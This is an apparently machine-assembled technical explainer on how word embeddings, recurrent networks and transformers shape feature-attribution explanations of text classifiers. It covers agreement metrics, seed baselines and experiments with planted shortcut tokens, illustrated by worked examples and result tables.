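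The error in this approximation was around 10% of the size of the hidden state for a single step. Over a whole review the errors accumulate, and the linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the original. However, a linear model that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A classifier based on word counts scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On reviews from the film site IMDB it scored 88.5%, beating all four recurrent networks. The additive behaviour may therefore reflect the review datasets as much as the LSTMs.

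Context enters through the Jacobians. Because F is nonlinear, B depends on the current state, so the same vector for "dull" can push the state in a different direction after "never". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a mechanism like this handles phrases such as "not bad", but they did not identify it. *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) reports that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later found that a modifier word moves the state into an additional subspace while the network continues to keep its running total.

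### More than two labels

Aitken and colleagues extended the analysis to tasks with N mutually exclusive labels and found that the attractor has N − 1 dimensions. The output layer computes N scores, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the network only needs to track N − 1 differences. In networks that sorted news items into three subjects, the hidden states filled a rough equilateral triangle with a corner for each subject. "Football" moved the state towards the sports corner from almost anywhere in the triangle, and most other words moved it little. The N − 1 rule also held for artificial languages with up to ten labels.

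Networks that predicted ordered labels, from one to five stars, needed only two dimensions instead of four. One direction roughly tracked sentiment and the other intensity, so "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. An explanation with a single score per word would miss one of these directions. The network also needed two dimensions when two emotion labels could each apply or not, because it had to decide on each label separately.

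*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) later found a less regular pattern in recurrent networks trained to recognise seven kinds of request to a voice assistant, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The rule predicts six dimensions, but the number varied with the sizes of the embedding and the hidden layer, and some networks used fewer than six without losing accuracy. The paper lists the fixed points of four networks, each of which had only three to five stable ones. Those networks had 10 or 16 hidden units, compared with 256 in the GRUs that Aitken and colleagues trained on real text, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

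None of these results shows what GloVe vectors do to a recurrent classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not mention pretrained embeddings. Aitken and colleagues learned 128-dimensional vectors from the labelled texts, and for the artificial languages they gave each word its own input unit. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained their embeddings from scratch. When the embeddings are learned, training can adjust both the word vectors and the input Jacobian until positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions. If GloVe vectors are frozen, it can adjust only the Jacobian. "Good" and "bad" occur near many of the same words, so their GloVe vectors may be similar, and the Jacobian would then have to amplify a small difference between them. A line attractor could still form, but these experiments did not test whether one does.

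### How transformers mix tokens

A transformer does not need to carry information through every intervening word. At position j, an attention head computes positive weights αⱼ₁, αⱼ₂, … that add up to one and forms the weighted sum

αⱼ₁Ve₁ + αⱼ₂Ve₂ + … + αⱼₙVeₙ,

where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors entering the layer and V is a learned matrix. The layer combines the results of several heads and adds them to eⱼ. After one layer, the vector at "dull" can already contain information about "never". In the next layer, the classification token can receive that information from the position of "dull" without attending to "never" at all. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices from successive layers, tries to trace such indirect routes.

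Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in pretrained BERT with derivatives. If eⱼ is now the vector at position j after some layer and xᵢ the input vector at position i, the share of token i in eⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

They computed these shares for 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, with an average length of 58 tokens.

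| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens counted equally, each would have a share of about 1.7%, so a position's own token remains important even in the top layer. Most of the context comes from nearby words, although distant ones contribute more in later layers. The shares depend on the size of the derivatives but not their direction, so small effects from many context words count in full even where they would cancel out.

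A word can still be recovered from its vector when its share is low, meaning that the vector responds mostly to changes in other words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer back to the input vectors and looked up the nearest input token in the same text. This identified the correct token 93% of the time, though choosing among a few dozen tokens is much easier than choosing among BERT's whole vocabulary.

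Ethayarajh compared the vectors that BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 give the same word in different sentences. The average cosine similarity of these vectors is the word's self-similarity, which is 1 for a static embedding. Unrelated words also have similar vectors in the models' upper layers (in GPT-2's last layer their cosine similarity is close to 1), so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words. The corrected self-similarity fell from lower to upper layers in all three models. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values, although they hardly have multiple senses. Ethayarajh concludes that how much a word's vectors vary depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of meanings.

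In upper layers, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more alike in ELMo but mostly less alike in BERT, though BERT's stayed more similar than those of random words. An explanation that scores upper-layer vectors may therefore distinguish the words of a sentence less clearly in ELMo. Very similar vectors are also one suspected cause of poor rationales.

### Measurements on recent models

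Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found a similar pattern in words that carry little information by themselves. The vectors of these words varied the most across sentences, which suggests that the words absorb more from their context. They studied ten models, from BERT to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and present their main results for Llama 3.2-1B. To estimate how much information a word carries by itself, they inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word shifted the model's answers from the average. They then placed the same words in 128 sentence templates and compared each word's vectors across them.

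A context word also changed some words' vectors more than others. For example, "man" changed the vector for "who" more than the vector for "which". In the heist review, the upper-layer vector for "is" may thus contain a good deal of information from "never" and "dull".

Word identity nevertheless remains prominent through most of a large model. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) collected 10,000 occurrences of nouns from Wikipedia and examined the nearest neighbours of each occurrence's vector in Qwen3-8B. In early and middle layers, almost all neighbours were occurrences of the same noun. When the sample contained many different nouns, the proportion fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers, still far above chance. This is compatible with Ethayarajh's results, because a word's vectors can vary a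 lot between sentences and still be closer to one another than to those of other words.

Mixing can also be fastest at one depth while its accumulated effect is greatest at another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) measures how evenly each position spreads its attention. By this measure, mixing often peaks in early layers, although it can be heavy in the middle layers of Llama models. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the total information in a hidden vector and finds that it increases with depth in Llama 3.2-1B.

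Llama and Qwen process text only from left to right, so their vector for "never" cannot contain information about the later word "dull", whereas BERT's can. These measurements all come from pretrained models, and fine-tuning one to classify reviews could change how it mixes information between tokens.

### What single hidden units respond to

Some explanations describe hidden units instead of scoring words. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for a logical formula that is true of the same inputs that activate a unit. They applied the method to a natural language inference model that encodes two sentences with a bidirectional LSTM and compares them in further layers. They explained units in the last hidden layer, where each unit can depend on every word of both sentences.

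The basic concepts were mostly simple, such as whether the first sentence contains "man" or the second contains an adjective. Mu and Andreas used the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech and four levels of word overlap between the sentences. The search starts with single concepts, extends them with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. To score a formula L for a unit, it uses the intersection over union:

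IoU = (inputs where the unit is active and L is true) / (inputs where the unit is active or L is true).

A score of 1 means that the formula and the unit pick out exactly the same inputs.

For unit 870, the main part of the best five-concept formula is that "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The unit's output weights raise the score for "contradiction" and lower it for "entailment", the label for a conclusion that follows. So the unit seems to detect a crude cue for contradiction, that only the first sentence mentions a man. But the formula's IoU with the unit is only 0.123. If each picked out 1,000 inputs, they would share about 219. In one of the examples that Mu and Andreas print for this unit, the first sentence has "guy" instead of "man", so the formula is false even though the unit is strongly active.

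Other units had closer matches, such as unit 39, where a formula based mainly on "nobody" in the second sentence reached an overlap score of 0.465. Mu and Andreas tested that description with a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, changing the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The model switched to "contradiction", although they judged the correct answer to be "neutral". This is better evidence than the overlap score because it shows that the description can predict an error. But the edit changed the model's input, which could have affected other units too, so it does not prove that unit 39 alone caused the switch.

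The main text of the paper does not name the embeddings that the inference model used. GloVe appears only in the search, where one operator expands a word to its five nearest neighbours in the GloVe table. The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. It does not include word order, so the best formula for a unit that responded to the phrase "never dull" would be "never AND dull".

In BERT, single units match words poorly. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) used gradient ascent to construct the input vector that most strongly activates a given unit, whether or not that vector corresponds to a real word. Across 924 units in pretrained BERT, the constructed vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The most effective real word for each unit produced 1.28 on average, about 3% as much.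 The constructed vectors were also far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

Baeumel and colleagues selected the 250 units that a word activated most strongly relative to each unit's maximum, then constructed an input for the whole group. The nearest word to this input was the original word in 67% of cases, but never when they used only ten units. They suggest that BERT may encode a word in 250 to 450 units, but acknowledge that the test is somewhat circular because they chose the units by their response to the word.

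The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an artificial vector might activate a unit far more strongly than any word does, even if the unit responds to only one family of words. Baeumel and colleagues note that their constructed inputs may be adversarial, meaning they exploit regions of the vector space that real text never reaches. They also gave BERT only one word at a time, so their experiment does not show what the units do in context.

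These two studies differ in encoder, training and standard of success, so they do not show that static embeddings produce more interpretable units. Mu and Andreas examined the last hidden layer of a model trained for a particular task and accepted formulas with low overlap. Baeumel and colleagues sampled all twelve layers of a BERT that had no task training and compared real words with an unrestricted optimum.

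### Credit for words that interact

Unit 870 also raises a problem for word scores. Its formula depends partly on the absence of "man" from the second sentence, and a heatmap cannot highlight a word that is not there. Even when all the relevant words are present, their credit may not be well defined. Suppose a classifier gives these scores, with the rest of the review unchanged:

| Words present | Score |
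|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" only | 0 |
| "dull" only | −2 |
| both | +1 |

Deleting "dull" from the full phrase lowers the score from 1 to 0, so "dull" seems to deserve a credit of +1. Adding "dull" to a review without "never" changes the score by −2. The average of the two is −0.5. All three numbers describe the same model correctly, yet they disagree even about the sign. The two deletion effects also add up to 4 (3 for "never" and 1 for "dull"), although the phrase as a whole contributes only 1. The excess of 3 is the interaction between the words:

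f(both) − f("never" only) − f("dull" only) + f(neither) = 1 − 0 + 2 + 0 = 3.

In a classifier that sums word vectors, this quantity is always zero.

Input words interact in a transformer because attention weights depend on the text and because the layers apply other nonlinear functions. Token mixing alone is not enough. If the layers combined their input vectors linearly and in fixed proportions, every final vector would contain a part of every token, but the output would still be an exact sum over the input words. Scores for the input words would therefore remain exact, while scores for the final vectors would be misleading, because part of the credit for "never" would appear at the position of "dull". The low own-token shares in BERT are thus a reason to distrust explanations that assign upper-layer vectors to single words, but they don't measure how strongly the input words interact.

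Running the four versions of many phrases through an LSTM on GloVe vectors and through BERT would measure that directly. The line-attractor account predicts small interactions for most word pairs in the LSTM, with modifiers such as "never" as the main exceptions. It makes no prediction for BERT. Neither the recurrent-network studies nor the measurements of token mixing included this comparison.

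## Measuring how far two models' explanations differ

Suppose that a GloVe classifier and a BERT classifier both label the heist review positive, and that an attribution method gives its six words these invented scores:

| Word | GloVe model | BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| heist | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| never | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| bank | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| the | 0.04 | 0.07 |

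The two explanations clearly differ. Comparing the models over thousands of reviews requires a measure of how much their explanations differ, and some idea of how large that difference would be if the embedding had no effect.

### Two measures of agreement

The usual measure looks only at the k highest-scoring words. If A and B are the two top-k lists, their Jaccard overlap is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

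J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

With k = 3, the lists are {heist, dull, never} and {never, dull, is}. They share two of their four distinct words, so their Jaccard value J is 0.5. Some studies divide the number of shared words by k instead, which gives 2/3. Two lists of k words that share s words have J = s/(2k − s), so a Jaccard value of 0.5 means that two thirds of each list also appears in the other.

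Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking. It takes every pair of words and checks whether the two explanations put them in the same order. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D)/(C + D).

Six words form 15 pairs. The two explanations rank nine of these pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order ("heist" and "never", for example), so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings.

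Kendall's tau gives a swap of two unimportant words, such as "is" and "the", as much weight as a swap of the two most important words. Jaccard overlap compares only the lists of top-ranked words and ignores the order within them. It usually ignores the sign of the scores too, because most studies rank words by absolute score. Jaccard overlap can show that two models use different cues, but it will often miss cases where they combine the same cues differently.

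Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most important information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also considered the order of those features, and 19 considered the sign. Krishna and colleagues therefore also define stricter measures, including one that counts a shared word only if it has the same rank in both lists. In the example, only "dull" does, so the shared fraction falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

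### Matching words across tokenizers

Explanations assign scores to word fragments for BERT and to whole words for a GloVe model, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, use character positions to add each fragment's score to the word that contains it. If a fragment straddles two words, they split its score in proportion to how many of its characters fall in each word. This keeps the total score over the text the same. In their example, a word occupies characters 2 to 5, one fragment covers characters 2 and 3, and another covers 4 to 6. The word gets all of the first fragment's score and two thirds of the second's.

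Adding the scores of a word's fragments is one of several ways to merge them, and the choice can change the ranking. BERT's tokenizer splits "deftly" into "def" and "tly". If these fragments score 0.12 and 0.10 and the word "suspense" scores 0.15, the sum ranks "deftly" first with 0.22, while the mean or the maximum ranks "suspense" first. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so adding unsigned scores tends to move rare words up BERT's lists but not a GloVe model's. If the scores are signed, fragments with opposite signs can cancel when added. A careful researcher would check that the result of a comparison holds under other merging rules.

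### Overlap by chance

Two lists can share words even if neither has anything to do with the models. If someone draws k words at random from n distinct words, and then does so again, each word on the first list has a probability of k/n of being on the second. The lists therefore share k²/n words on average. Two random top-10 lists from a review with 40 distinct words share 2.5, and a pair with that many in common has a Jaccard value of 2.5/17.5, or about 0.14. With 20 distinct words, they share 5 and the value is 5/15, about 0.33. In general, the chance level is roughly

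k/(2n − k).

An overlap of 0.33 therefore suggests some agreement beyond chance in a long review but none in a short one. Setting k to a fixed fraction of the words in the text removes most of this dependence on length. If k is a quarter of the words, the chance level is about 0.14 at any length.

Even so, overlapping more than random lists do is only weak evidence that two models agree. In every model that Lai and colleagues examined, determiners such as "the" were under-represented among the important words. If two models both give function words little importance, their top words come from a smaller pool. For example, if only 15 of the 40 words in a review carry content, random top-10 lists drawn from those 15 have an overlap of about 0.5. Two classifiers could therefore reach that value even if they agreed only that function words are unimportant.

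### Five models on three datasets

Lai and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of explanations across text classifiers. They trained two linear support vector machines (SVMs), which give each word one coefficient and differ in how they penalise large coefficients. They also trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, an LSTM with an attention layer, and BERT. The tasks were to classify Yelp reviews (12,000 reviews) and single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by paid workers (1,200 reviews). BERT was the most accurate model on every task. On the film sentences it scored 92.2%, compared with 82.6% for the LSTM and 80.8% for the better SVM.

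They explained each prediction in three ways. Built-in importance comes from the model itself: coefficient size for the SVM, the average reduction in training loss from splitting on a word for XGBoost, and attention weights for the LSTM and BERT. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, and they used 1,000 copies. SHAP averages a word's effect over combinations of the other words. For the two neural models, they approximated this average using gradients.

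The average Jaccard overlap of the ten most important words on Yelp, using built-in importance, was as follows:

| | XGBoost | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | | | 0.21 |

The two SVMs had an overlap of 0.76. The LSTM and BERT had an overlap of 0.21, or about three and a half shared words in ten. Yelp reviews had 134.6 tokens on average. If about 90 of these were distinct words, random lists would have an overlap of about 0.06, so the LSTM and BERT lists overlapped more than expected by chance.

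One example is a review of a burrito restaurant that Lai and colleagues print in full. By attention weight, the LSTM's and BERT's lists share five of their ten words ("me", "relatively", "enough", "ingredients" and "quick"), for an overlap of 0.33. The LSTM's list also includes "fresh" and "favorite", while BERT's includes the full stop. With LIME, both lists include "fresh" and "favorite", but they share only two other words, "cause" and "and", so the overlap falls to 0.25.

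Over whole datasets, LIME usually had the opposite effect, making different models look more alike than built-in importance did. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because LIME depends only on a model's outputs, not on how it computes them. Another likely reason is that comparing built-in importance across models means comparing unlike quantities, such as a coefficient and an attention weight. The published descriptions of BERT's attention weights also conflict. In *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan describe eight layers and take the weights from the last token, whereas the appendix to the full paper describes twelve layers and the first token.

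To test whether two models give more similar reasons when they agree on the label, Lai and colleagues split the texts by whether the models made the same prediction. For the SVM and the LSTM, overlap on the film sentences was generally higher when the models agreed. On the hotel reviews, overlap was sometimes lower when they agreed, regardless of the explanation method, and the same happened with LIME on Yelp. Lai and colleagues also report this breakdown for other pairs, including XGBoost and BERT, but not for the LSTM and BERT.

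Ranking words by the absolute size of their scores may partly account for this. For example, one model might give "never" a score of +1.1 and "dull" −1.0, while another gives them +1.0 and −1.1. If no other words affect the result, the models output opposite labels but rank the same two words highest. Conversely, a long positive review may contain a dozen words of praise, and two models can both classify it correctly by relying on different ones.

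Overlap also tended to be lower in longer texts, partly because the chance level k/(2n − k) falls as n grows. A correlation between length and raw overlap cannot separate this effect from real disagreement.

The main limitation for studying embeddings is that the LSTM and BERT also differed in encoder, pretraining and accuracy. Lai and colleagues name no pretrained vectors for the LSTM and list its embedding size among the settings they tuned. It therefore probably learned its word vectors from the labelled texts alone, which would mean that the 0.21 does not compare GloVe with BERT. They also did not compare two LSTMs, or two BERTs, trained from different random starting points.

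### The seed baseline

A number called the seed controls the random choices made in training a neural network. The seed baseline is the difference between the explanations of models that differ only in their random initialisation. If the explanations from two copies of the same classifier with different seeds have an overlap of only 0.6, then an overlap of 0.6 between a GloVe model and a BERT model is no evidence that the embedding matters.

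Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured this baseline for four pretrained encoders: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each. The datasets were financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies labelled by profession. For each encoder and dataset, they trained two classifiers with the same data and settings but different initial weights in the layers above the encoder. Each pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of test texts. On a sample of up to 1,000 texts, they compared the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens wherever the labels agreed.

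They used four attribution methods, the simplest of which was the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients averages it along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. KernelSHAP replaces sets of tokens and fits their contributions to the resulting outputs. Averaged over the four datasets, the Jaccard overlaps were:

| Encoder | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP |
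|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

All of these are far above the chance level of about 0.14 but far below 1. Overlap varied a good deal between texts. Both BERT classifiers predicted a positive label for a text describing a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". One classifier's top six tokens included "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly". They shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 0.2. For another sentence, about "an infectious cultural fable", the two lists contained exactly the same five tokens.

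The baseline depends on both the encoder and the attribution method. With integrated gradients, it ranged from 0.35 for RoBERTa on the headlines to 0.82 for DistilBERT on the full film reviews. A study of GloVe and BERT therefore cannot use the same baseline for both models.

These figures probably understate the variation an LSTM would show. Zafar and colleagues never re-initialised the pretrained encoder and fine-tuned at most its last two layers, so most of the weights in each pair of classifiers were identical. An LSTM on GloVe vectors starts with random weights throughout its encoder, so training runs with different seeds can diverge more. Zafar and colleagues did not test any static embeddings.

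In a second test, Zafar and colleagues compared a trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same encoder but new random weights in the layers above it. An explanation of what the classifier has learned should change a great deal. Averaged over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder, the overlaps were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
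| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Plain gradient explanations for a trained classifier overlapped as much with those for an untrained classifier as with those for its trained twin. This is likely because the shared encoder largely determines which tokens have large gradients, regardless of what the layers above it have learned. Gradient scores for GloVe and BERT models could therefore differ because the encoders respond differently to certain tokens, even if both classifiers had learned to use the same cues. This concern applies less to KernelSHAP, whose overlap fell by more than half when the training of the upper layers was undone.

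A simple way to take the baseline into account is to train several models with each embedding and compute three averages. Let O₁₁ be the average overlap between models that share the first embedding, O₂₂ the average between models that share the second, and O₁₂ the average between models with different embeddings. The effect of the embedding is then

Δ = (O₁₁ + O₂₂)/2 − O₁₂.

If the embedding makes no difference to the lists, the three averages are equal and Δ is zero, apart from sampling error. In an invented example with average overlaps of 0.65 within one embedding and 0.55 within the other, a cross-embedding overlap of 0.58 gives Δ = 0.02, which is hardly an effect, while an overlap of 0.35 gives Δ = 0.25. Δ can also be positive because one embedding makes the lists more erratic without favouring particular words, so the three averages should be reported with it.

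### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Many different models can be equally accurate, which researchers often call the Rashomon effect. Three studies from 2026 measure how this affects explanations, though only one of them uses neural text classifiers.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared types of model on 24 tabular datasets, from medical records to credit applications. The main experiment used four tree-based models and logistic regression, and kept only the cases where all five made the same prediction. Thackshanaramana measured the agreement between two models' SHAP scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On a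 dataset of incomes, SHAP attributed XGBoost's predictions mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression's to education, sex and age.

Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close this gap, because trees can represent interactions between features and a linear model cannot. The argument applies well to comparing a bag of word vectors with an encoder that can let "never" reverse the meaning of "dull". It applies much less to comparing an LSTM with a transformer, since both can represent that interaction.

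In a further experiment, neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another and 0.51 with tree-based models, while tree-based models averaged 0.72 among themselves. The gap between the two types would be 0.04 with only the neural baseline and 0.21 with only the tree baseline; the formula for Δ gives 0.13. An experimenter who retrained only the tree-based models, which were more stable, would therefore have overestimated the difference.

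In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness in retraining. They trained sets of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training examples, only the units that dropout switched off, or all three. They compared the top features of accurate models that predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap, and varying all three had a similar effect. The three sources differed much less on images, but the image networks had a different architecture, so the type of data may not be the cause. For text, the result suggests that a baseline should vary at least the initial weights, and that varying only the order of the data might make explanations look more stable than they are.

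The study closest to text classification with BERT is *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, by Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 100 times with different seeds to tell news from opinion articles. They compared the models' explanations of ten short texts with highlights from about 42 readers. They computed the explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the tokens.

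To measure agreement, Bogaert and colleagues correlated each explanation with the average of all the others and then took the mean of these correlations. Once they counted enough tokens, this mean levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion pieces. These values are probably higher than the correlation between two individual models, because averaging 99 explanations removes most of their noise. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation r, the correlation between one explanation and the average of many others is about √r. The correlation between two models would then be about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion pieces.

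Agreement fell among both people and models when only the single most important token counted, but it fell much more among the models. People mostly marked a few longer passages, while the models spread their scores over many separate tokens. Sorting the models' scores into four levels, like the readers' highlighting colours, narrowed the gap. Bogaert and colleagues warn that the metric may account for some of this narrowing, since grouping scores creates ties and can raise correlations even when the reasoning is no more similar. The same caution applies to comparisons between embeddings if one method produces many tied or zero scores.

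Fifty-seven models classified one opinion piece as news, and 43 classified it as opinion. The first group gave most weight to "autorise" ("authorises"), the main verb of a quotation, and the second to "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right". The highest-scoring words of the two groups barely overlapped. This differs from the mixed results of Lai and colleagues, but relevance propagation explains the predicted class, so the two groups' explanations were for different classes. A study of embeddings should therefore report the texts on which the models agree separately from those on which they disagree.

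### Exchanging only the embedding

None of these studies changed only the classifier's word vectors. Doing so would take fairly little compute. One could train 20 LSTMs of the same size on the same labelled reviews, ten with frozen GloVe vectors and ten with frozen fastText vectors, using the same ten seeds for each group. Both sets of vectors would have the same vocabulary and length, and the two models sharing a seed would start from the same LSTM weights and see the reviews in the same order. One could then apply the same attribution method, with the same settings, to all 20 models on the same test reviews.

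This gives 45 pairs of models within each embedding and 100 pairs across them, enough to estimate O₁₁, O₂₂ and O₁₂. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of them. A suitable test would shuffle the labels "GloVe" and "fastText", swapping them only between two models that share a seed, and recompute Δ each time. If few shuffles give a Δ as large as the original, the seeds alone are unlikely to explain it.

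Other embeddings can take the place of fastText, and each comparison answers a narrower question:

| Embeddings compared | What changes |
|---|---|
| GloVe and fastText | how the static vectors were trained |
| GloVe and a static table averaged from BERT's vectors | the source of the static vectors |
| The same averaged table and frozen BERT vectors | whether a word's vector depends on its sentence |

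The last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of context. Both sets of vectors come from the same pretrained network and have the same length, and the LSTM above them is identical. However, BERT's layers run in only one of the two conditions. Because these layers mix information across tokens, the attribution method must score the original words, for instance by replacing a word before BERT processes the text.

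Accuracy would probably still vary between embeddings, so it would help to report Δ separately for reviews that all the models label correctly, although those may be easier reviews with many redundant cues. Planting a known cue in some of the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did, would also check the attribution method. If every model demonstrably relies on the planted word but the method ranks it highly for only one embedding, the difference comes from the method. If Δ is large on ordinary reviews and the method finds the planted word equally well in all the models, it is more likely that the embedding has changed which words the classifier uses.

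## Gradient and perturbation explanations on GloVe and BERT models

The experiment with 20 LSTMs would measure the effect of an embedding with one attribution method, and another method could give a different result. Some methods find the important words in an LSTM but miss them in BERT, and others do the reverse, partly because the methods use the word vectors differently.

### Where the embedding enters each formula

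Let f be the model's score for the predicted class. The gradient for word i, written ∇ᵢf, lists the partial derivative of f with respect to each number in the word's vector xᵢ. The simplest method scores a word by the length of its gradient:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf‖.

This gradient norm measures how strongly f responds when the word's vector moves a small distance in the direction that changes f most. It has no sign, and it depends on the scale of the embedding. Doubling every vector in the table and halving the weights that multiply them leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged but halves all the gradient norms. The raw norms of a GloVe model and BERT are therefore not comparable, but the rankings of words by norm within a text are.

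Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the vector:

sᵢ = xᵢ·∇ᵢf = ‖xᵢ‖ ‖∇ᵢf‖ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the two. Doubling the table leaves this score unchanged. The vector's length now matters, though: if two words have the same gradient and the same angle, the one with the longer vector gets the higher score.

In the averaging classifier, the gradient is u/n for every word, so the gradient norm gives "heist" and "the" the same score. Gradient times input instead gives each word u·xᵢ/n, which is exactly its contribution.

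Integrated gradients averages the gradient at m points on the straight line from a baseline b, the vectors of an empty or uninformative text, to the real input x:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m.

If f changes smoothly along the line and m is large, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). The embedding determines which baselines are available. A GloVe model can use zeros or the vector for unknown words, while BERT also has vectors for its mask and padding tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three baselines for RoBERTa: the mask vector, the padding vector and the mean of all the input vectors. The points between the baseline and the text do not correspond to real words in either kind of model.

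LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, with zᵢ = 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 if it does not:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ.

Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and wᵢ is the score of word i. The formula contains no word vectors, but the embedding still affects the scores because, when a word is missing, the classifier has to process either the vector of an unknown-word or mask token in its place or a shorter text.

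### Planted words in an LSTM and in BERT

Bastings and colleagues tested these four methods on the classifiers in which they had planted shortcuts. They used single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. Each dataset had three versions. In the first, a single invented token determined the label. In the second, an invented token determined the label only if a second special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. For the two-token shortcuts, they inserted one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative by itself.

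They measured success by precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens (one or two). It is the share of planted tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test texts. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
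| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The integrated gradients results in the table use the unknown-word baseline for the LSTM and the mask baseline for BERT. The LIME results use 3,000 copies with unknown-word tokens replacing the missing words. A random ranking of the LSTM's tokens never scored above 0.10.

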